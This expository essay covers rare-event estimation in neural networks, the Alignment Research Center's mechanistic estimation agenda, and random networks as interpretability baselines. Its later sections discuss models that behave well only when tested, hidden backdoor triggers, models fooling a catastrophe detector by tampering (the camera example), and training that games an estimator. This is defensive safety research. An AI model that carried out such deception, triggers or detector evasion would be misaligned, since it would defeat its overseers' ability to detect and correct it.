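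*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examined the spectra of weight matrices from many published networks. In smaller and older networks, most of the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with a few larger values outside this bulk. In more modern networks, the spectrum had a heavy tail, with no clear boundary between signal and noise. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a random-matrix model for such tails. The model produces power laws at both ends of the spectrum, partly because of correlations in the data.

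Researchers disagree about how much the smallest singular values matter. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed the components with the smaller singular values from selected matrices of trained language models. This sometimes improved accuracy on reasoning tasks without further training, which suggests that the removed components were mostly noise. But in *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2025) found departures from random-matrix theory among both the smallest and the largest singular values of pretrained transformers. Removing the values that departed from the theory damaged the models' predictions far more than removing values from the bulk.

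The two results are compatible, because Sharma and colleagues chose the matrices where removal helped. A singular value's size is also a poor guide to its importance. A direction v with singular value s contributes s² times the mean square of the activations along v to the mean squared length of the output. If activations are ten times as large along one direction as along another, a singular value of 0.1 for the first contributes as much as a singular value of 1 for the second. A network may also need a small singular value to suppress a strong signal. An estimator that replaced everything except the outliers with fresh random weights could therefore make serious errors.

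### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu (not Wilson Wu, who worked on random MLPs) and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that the model gives a particular next token its highest score. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, each with independently drawn tokens. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as estimated from reference runs on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each method could use roughly 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

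Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more likely and corrects for the change:

probability = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs the target, and 0 otherwise],

where p is the original distribution. The first method raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's score according to the model's gradients, but treats each position separately. The second, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those with a high target score. It can therefore exploit interactions between tokens.

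The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not need to find an input that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final hidden vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and the other the remainder. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each run with the remainder from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and sorting avoids having to check them one by one.

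The measure of error for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

By this measure, a loss of 1.5 means an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The table gives losses averaged over the eight input distributions. The first column shows the loss of the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Layers | Constant | Gaussian fit | Quadratic logit decomposition | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings |
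|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach at every model size. The version that treats tokens separately was best for the one-layer model, and the Metropolis–Hastings version was best for the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. The Gaussian fit was only slightly more accurate than a constant prediction. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the scores described their tails poorly. In random MLPs, by contrast, a Gaussian corrected by a third cumulant gave useful estimates far into the tail.

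Quadratic logit decomposition works best when both parts contribute equally to the event. It then needs only about 1/√p runs for an event with probability p, or 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. Wu and Hilton ran it with many more samples than the budget allowed, and its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. An unequal split could not explain this, because enough samples would make up for it. They conclude that the two parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

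The ranking depends on how one scores the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, partly because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero.

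Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches among final hidden vectors instead of texts. It draws vectors from a fitted distribution, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept, so nine stages that each keep a tenth of the vectors give an estimate of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

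The activations are far enough from Gaussian to affect the fit. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In their tuning runs, the median loss was about five times higher with a Gaussian. The Student-t version still treats the rescaled coordinates as independent, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to this simplified distribution. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event with probability one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

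None of these experiments tests a method that works from the weights alone. Even the activation methods start by running the model on sampled inputs, and they use only its last hidden layer. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has yet shown mechanistic estimates can match sampling in realistic transformers. In principle, mechanistic estimates could do better than sampling in some cases. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given hash would be infeasible, but one could easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

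### Advice for the estimator

Cumulant propagation discards high-order cumulants, but a learned feature can make some of them large. Suppose training adds 0.3s to many pre-activations, where s is a shared quantity with variance 1 and third cumulant 1. This adds 0.3³, or 0.027, to the joint third cumulant of any three of them. In a random network of width n = 256, such cumulants are typically of order 1/n, or about 0.004. Training also adjusts the next layer's weights to use s, so these contributions may add up instead of cancelling.

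The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" about which of them to track. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. The algorithm for random networks is the base case, and the inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice with every gradient step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that random networks need no advice because they have no structure to point out.

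*Competing with sampling* states the Alignment Research Center's goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation, no longer than a constant times the number of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator match the accuracy of sampling with the same compute. An explanation could satisfy this trivially by containing the answer, so the conjecture requires accurate answers to randomly chosen questions about the network. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the hope is that one explanation of roughly a trillion parameters would be enough for a trillion-parameter network. A very specific question might need additional advice about as long as the question itself.

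*Competing with sampling* uses an example to distinguish what advice should contain from what the estimator has to compute. A circuit takes 100 random bits. A simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Parts of the circuit may be correlated because they reuse the same bits, in which case the advice should describe the correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then identify those ten bits, and the estimator should check as many combinations as its budget allows.

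An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so another version of the conjecture adds an algorithm that builds the explanation alongside training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, their structure might be detectable only while it was forming.

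One proposal is to use as advice a new probability distribution over weights, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For instance, the distribution might combine a known low-rank part with independent noise. An estimator could then average over the noise much as it does in a random network. The distribution is also a compressed description of the weights, since one needs to record only the structure and the remaining random choices.

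The Alignment Research Center itself doubts that this works in its present form. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose a network applies such a function to its weights, then uses the output as the weights for the rest of its calculation. The output may have a simple structure that controls the network's behaviour, while the original weights look random and cannot be compressed efficiently. A useful description would then have to describe the function's output rather than the original weights.

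Advice could take other forms. Hilton says that advice in the practical algorithms so far might look like a matrix's singular value decomposition, but the conjecture allows any string of bits. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests a series of programs that generate the network, each longer but faster than the last. It also says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

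Another problem is that we usually know a trained network's input distribution only through examples. ARC would accept sampling to estimate this distribution, since nobody has optimised the input data to deceive the estimator. In ARC's simplest example, the inputs are Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from T examples and then calculate the average output exactly for that estimate. For a single ReLU with an input of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is about 0.25/T, compared with 0.341/T for averaging the outputs directly. ARC has spent little time on realistic distributions.

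### Trained networks with 10 to 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough to study weight by weight. ARC has worked longest on the recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons with the same weights at every step. These networks are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in the sequence. ARC aims to use a network's weights to estimate its accuracy on standard Gaussian inputs.

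| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and the difference between its two output scores is a linear function in each. In four wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients for the two inputs agree only to about one part in 2,048, so the boundary between the two answers is slightly tilted. The tilt causes an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach this precision.

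Going through every region is impractical for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

In the 432-parameter network, part of the mechanism is clear. Two neurons, a and b, together store the largest number so far, m = a + b. When a new number x arrives, the first neuron becomes m and the second becomes

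ReLU(x − m) = max(x, m) − m,

so their sum is the new maximum. Three more neurons use these two to calculate the maximum of the sequence with one number left out. This drops to the second-largest value when the missing number is the largest. ARC extended the idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

This partial explanation does not give an accurate estimate for the trained network. Most of the network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons. Sampling takes very little computation here. One input takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 inputs take 29 million and determine the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed matching this performance as an open challenge and would regard success on most of the larger *AlgZoo* models as a major breakthrough.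 It suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

Mikewins guesses that many simple networks of this kind may be not much harder to analyse than random MLPs, and perhaps easier. An algorithm that works for every trained network must be harder to find, because it would also have to handle networks that have barely begun training.

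## What could such predictions do for interpretability and safety?

Most safety tests run an AI system on many inputs and look for harmful outputs. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises the test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from the system's weights. More modestly, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can use the theory of random networks to work out what their measurements would look like if the network had learned nothing.

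### From rare failures to a training target

ARC's argument starts from a simple training scheme. Let M be the model and C a catastrophe detector, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector could be a group of language models that investigate the output together. For inputs x from a distribution D, the probability of a catastrophe is

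E[C(M(x))].

One optimiser adjusts D to maximise this average, which finds the situations where the model is most dangerous, and another adjusts M to minimise it. Running the detector on every output after deployment would be simpler, but it might take far more computation than running the model.

Sampling is too slow for this scheme if catastrophes are rare under D. ARC gives an example in which the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose analysis of M and D shows that the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one, while ARC estimates that three million inputs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

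Three million inputs are probably too few. With a million inputs per condition, each condition occurs only once on average, and there is a 75% chance that at least one never occurs, which makes the estimate zero. With 100 million inputs per condition, the typical error is about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ inputs for the same accuracy, so knowing the structure still reduces the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 100 billion.

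But this shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three true at once. The individual probabilities barely change, yet a catastrophe is a billion times as likely as estimated. Hidden triggers are a central worry in AI safety, so an estimator has to find such connections in the model's structure rather than assume there are none.

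There are also triggers that nobody can sample. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave badly only when its input contains those primes, and no test can include such an input until someone factors the number. ARC wants to train away even this behaviour, so D has to include distributions that one can define but not sample from.

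A differentiable estimate of a rare event's probability can guide training before the event has ever occurred. Suppose a neuron triggers a dangerous action when its pre-activation exceeds a threshold six standard deviations above its mean. If the pre-activation is Gaussian, this happens about once in a billion inputs. A training run of 100 million examples has only a 10% chance of including such an input, and until one appears, the gradient contains no information about the event. The formula for the Gaussian tail, however, has a useful derivative at every step. For instance, lowering the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation cuts the probability by 46%.

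Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training and suggest that it could produce a model that reliably avoids a dangerous event it has never encountered, even if the event later becomes more common. This is still a proposal. Cumulant propagation did estimate rare events in random networks better than sampling, and it could train a tiny student network, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues also note that in 2022 Fischer and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as MNIST, using estimates based on the cumulants of each class of inputs. None of these experiments involved training a network to avoid a rare event.

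Training a network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe also creates a new risk, because the optimiser can find weights for which the estimate is too low instead of making catastrophes rarer. An estimator that is accurate on typical networks may fail on networks trained to lower its estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture behind this plan is the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. The estimator averages over the random input x, while c is a context, which acts as a randomly chosen question about the network. ARC conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

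- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the squared error of averaging over 1/ε² random inputs. The estimator may depend on the architecture but not the weights, and the explanation may depend on the weights but not the context.

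Random MLPs are the special case where θ is empty and the weights are the context c. The estimator then needs no explanation, because there is no θ to explain, and its error only has to be small on average over the weights. In a trained network the weights are θ, so the inequality has to hold for those particular weights. The theorem of Wu and colleagues does not cover this case.

An example from ARC shows what the third condition rules out. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect a nonzero average, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the untested inputs to behave the same way. Likewise, good behaviour in 100 tests would not count as evidence about the next input.

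The conjecture is very ambitious, because one architecture it covers is a universal computer that treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. A single estimator would have to work for every such program, given a suitable explanation. ARC points out that this estimator could be adapted to every other architecture. Wu and colleagues give the example of two chess-playing networks. If the principle is true, we could estimate how often one network beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies, without having them play.

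An explanation is useful in practice only if someone can find it, so ARC's version of the conjecture for trained networks adds an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training. If explaining took exactly as long as training, safety would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase. This version fixes the training algorithm first and lets the explaining algorithm depend on it. But mechanistic training would use the explanations during training, so each algorithm would depend on the other, and the conjecture does not directly cover that case.

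Even if the principle is true, it does not guarantee useful estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator is given the time needed for a million runs. The variance of the detector's output is about 10⁻⁹, so the permitted squared error is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. This allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly 30 times the true probability, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the inequality. Zero would also satisfy it for any other event too rare to appear in the corresponding sample.

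ARC acknowledges that in the worst case it can only hope to match sampling. But it expects an estimator that always at least matches sampling to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. This is a second conjecture, and the safety argument depends on both.

A forum discussion of the proposal produced an argument for holding mechanistic estimators to a higher standard. If we treat one run of any sampling method, however sophisticated, as the network M, the principle requires a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time. Importance sampling can measure some events that plain sampling misses, so the estimator would have to measure them too. The argument is incomplete because it needs one estimator that works for any number of samples. It also doesn't help with a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, which no sampling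 method can find.

### How much of the plan exists

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's description of the agenda, lists five ingredients. The table compares them with what researchers have achieved so far.

| Ingredient | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Work for wide random MLPs of moderate depth and some simpler random problems |
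| Finding learned structure and turning it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real input distributions | Worked out for simple cases, such as a Gaussian with unknown mean |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work |
| Detecting good outputs produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture |

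The researcher considers the fourth ingredient the most neglected. One difficulty is rewarding actions that improve the world in the user's eventual judgment without rewarding actions that only influence that judgment.

### Is a random network a useful first case?

A random network contains no learned structure, so a method that works on it may be useless for trained networks. One reader of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) competition announcement suggested a second leaderboard for trained networks, and another supported the idea. ARC was also asked what evidence supported its decision to start with random networks.

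ARC replied that trained networks keep all the disorder of random ones and add learned structure to it. Interpretability studies often explain part of a behaviour and leave a messy remainder that may or may not matter, and nobody can tell which. With an estimator that handles pure disorder, researchers could measure the effect of the disorder and add learned structure step by step. If even random networks prove too hard, ARC would rather find out early and give up the project.

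One commenter doubted that the remainder in a trained network resembles Gaussian noise and expected it to have more structure, which could cause failures but could also help an estimator. Pretrained transformers depart from random-matrix theory, which supports this doubt. Random networks are a sensible place to begin because a general method has to work on them too, but success there is weak evidence that the method will extend to trained networks.

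In a contest on trained networks, contestants could train a predictor on thousands of similar networks, and it might be accurate on average without analysing how any of them work. For safety, this would be a poor substitute for that analysis, because a predictor fitted to ordinary networks could miss a network with an unusual hidden behaviour.

### An explanation that nobody can read

Most interpretability research tries to help people understand a network. People can't learn from an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁷ what the failure would look like or why it would happen. ARC accepts this. It expects that the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and wants an algorithm to read it. In *AlgZoo*, ARC goes further and equates an explanation of a model with a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In practice, it judges the estimate by its squared error for a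 given amount of compute.

This definition makes progress measurable, which is useful because researchers in the field often disagree about what counts as an explanation. Researchers can also use the estimate to answer narrower questions, because the context c could specify a topic or a type of user. But people cannot check the explanation if it is unreadable.

The estimator may not be able to check the explanation any better. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. An explaining algorithm that monitors the search can report this but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC considers a version in which the estimator gets more time and does not need to accept such claims unchecked. The time limit then grows by a factor equal to the number of weights, which could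 be a trillion, and ARC does not expect this to be feasible. Anyone relying on the estimate would therefore have to trust the process that produced the explanation.

### Can the detector be fooled?

An accurate estimate of C(M(x)) is reassuring only if the detector C recognises catastrophes. A model more capable than C could produce a harmful output that C classifies as harmless. Training the model to lower the estimate would encourage such outputs, since they lower it as effectively as safe outputs do.

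ARC's proposed answer is mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first make the detector good enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately trying to. They would then build an explanation of why the detector normally returns 0. An anomaly detector A would return 1 whenever the output looks safe for some other reason, and training would minimise

E[max(C(M(x)), A(x))].

The model would then have to be safe for the usual reason. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and cameras show whether the diamond is still there. The picture normally shows a diamond because there is one in the room. If the system tampers with the cameras, the picture looks the same but for a different reason.

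This is probably the weakest part of the plan. According to ARC's researcher, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it has mostly stopped while ARC concentrates on estimation. The researcher also admits they can't explain how it would work. The detector also makes estimation harder, because the estimator has to analyse C and M together. If C is a group of language models that discuss each output, C may be a more complicated computation than the model itself.

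### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Cryptographic scrambling could hide a network's structure from every efficient analysis of its finished weights. The matching sampling principle could still hold, because it requires only that a short explanation exists. Whoever scrambled the network could write that explanation down, but an outsider may have no feasible way to find it.

ARC therefore plans to monitor training, which its researcher believes is necessary for any probe of a network's internals that must withstand an adversary. If so, mainly developers could use the method, because an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights, or a company that downloads an open model, could not monitor the training.

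Nobody knows whether ordinary training ever produces a behaviour hidden this thoroughly. The cryptographic constructions are elaborate, and gradient descent is not designed to scramble anything. The objection is weaker against a method meant only for networks from known training procedures than against a claim to handle every possible network.

### What the competition results mean for the argument

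In the narrow, deep networks of the competition's first phase, the best documented entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs and were far more accurate than the entries that avoided sampling. A reader of ARC's proposal had anticipated this in 2025, arguing that the advantage comes from exploiting a network's structure, with or without sampling. The winning sets of input directions exploit this structure by relying on how ReLU networks scale their inputs and on the smoothness of the correlation map.

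These sets of test directions contain no randomness, but using them is still not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that untested directions behave like the tested ones. That assumption is very good for ordinary averages in random networks, but 66,048 test directions would almost certainly miss a trigger that occupies a billionth of the possible directions. The first phase is therefore evidence against ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods would win on random networks. Both that result and the success of mechanistic methods in the wider networks of the second phase are much weaker evidence about rare failures, which the competition did not measure.

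The shape of real models is somewhat encouraging for ARC. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width is 0.008, or 0.016 if its attention and MLP blocks count separately. Propagating third cumulants clearly beats sampling in random MLPs at about this ratio. But GPT-3 also has attention, skip connections and trained weights, which this comparison ignores.

### Random networks as a null model

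In statistics, a null model shows what a measurement would look like if the effect of interest were absent. A random network can serve as a null model for interpretability. If a method finds equally convincing features in a network before and after training, its results are not evidence of learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to a meaningful feature. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes, with trained weights and several kinds of random weights. They had a language model describe each latent from texts that activated it, then scored how well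 the description predicted which other texts would activate it. They also measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

In many settings, trained and random transformers had similar scores. The paper's later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describes this finding more precisely. A good average score therefore does not prove that the latents reflect something the model learned, although the finding does not show that the latents of trained models are meaningless.

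One reply is that a random transformer still processes meaningful text. Each word has its own embedding vector, and random layers preserve many of the differences between words. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but it reflects the input more than the network. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is.

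Mean-field theory could make this baseline more informative by predicting how much of the input survives at each depth. In the pre-norm calculation given earlier, the differences between tokens make up 45% of the mean square signal after 4 attention layers, 8% after 16 and 2% after 64. These figures leave out the MLP blocks, so they only illustrate the method. Still, the remaining differences explain why a sparse autoencoder could find word-specific latents in a random transformer, and their decline suggests that such latents should become harder to find with depth.

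The theory could also separate the effect of learning from that of weight size. Training usually changes the scale of the weights, so a freshly initialised network may differ from a trained one just because its weights are a different size. The recursions take the weight variance as an input, so a researcher could set it to match the trained network. But they cannot predict how well a language model will describe a latent, so they would only supplement experiments on random networks.

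Random networks also provide a baseline for simpler measurements. In a random ReLU network with He initialisation, the activations for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.83 after eight layers, so a similarity of 0.8 between two inputs in a trained network of this kind is not evidence that the network treats them as related. After 32 layers at width 256, about 30% of the neurons in a random network are almost always off and another 30% are almost always on, so inactive neurons alone do not show that a network has learned sparse features.

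### Testing one network for structure

These baselines are ensemble averages. A fixed-weight prediction could be a sharper null model because it gives an expected value for every neuron. One would run cumulant propagation on the trained weights as if they were random and compare the results with sampled averages. If a neuron's sampled average is many standard errors from the prediction, the weights must contain structure that the method does not account for.

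ARC relies on the same reasoning, which it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely in a random network, there should be a structural reason. In *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose studying a formal version of this idea in random networks. They prove that a wide random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if its activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean when its input is Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition and ordinary ReLU does not, which agrees with the correlation map.

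The neuron-by-neuron test remains a proposal, unlike the comparison by Heap and colleagues. It would need a reliable estimate of the method's error on random networks of the same shape, since approximation errors grow with depth and could be mistaken for learned structure. Even with that estimate, a deviation from the prediction could indicate learned structure, but a match wouldn't rule it out, because two learned effects can cancel in a neuron's average and a trigger that affects one input in a billion would hardly change the average.
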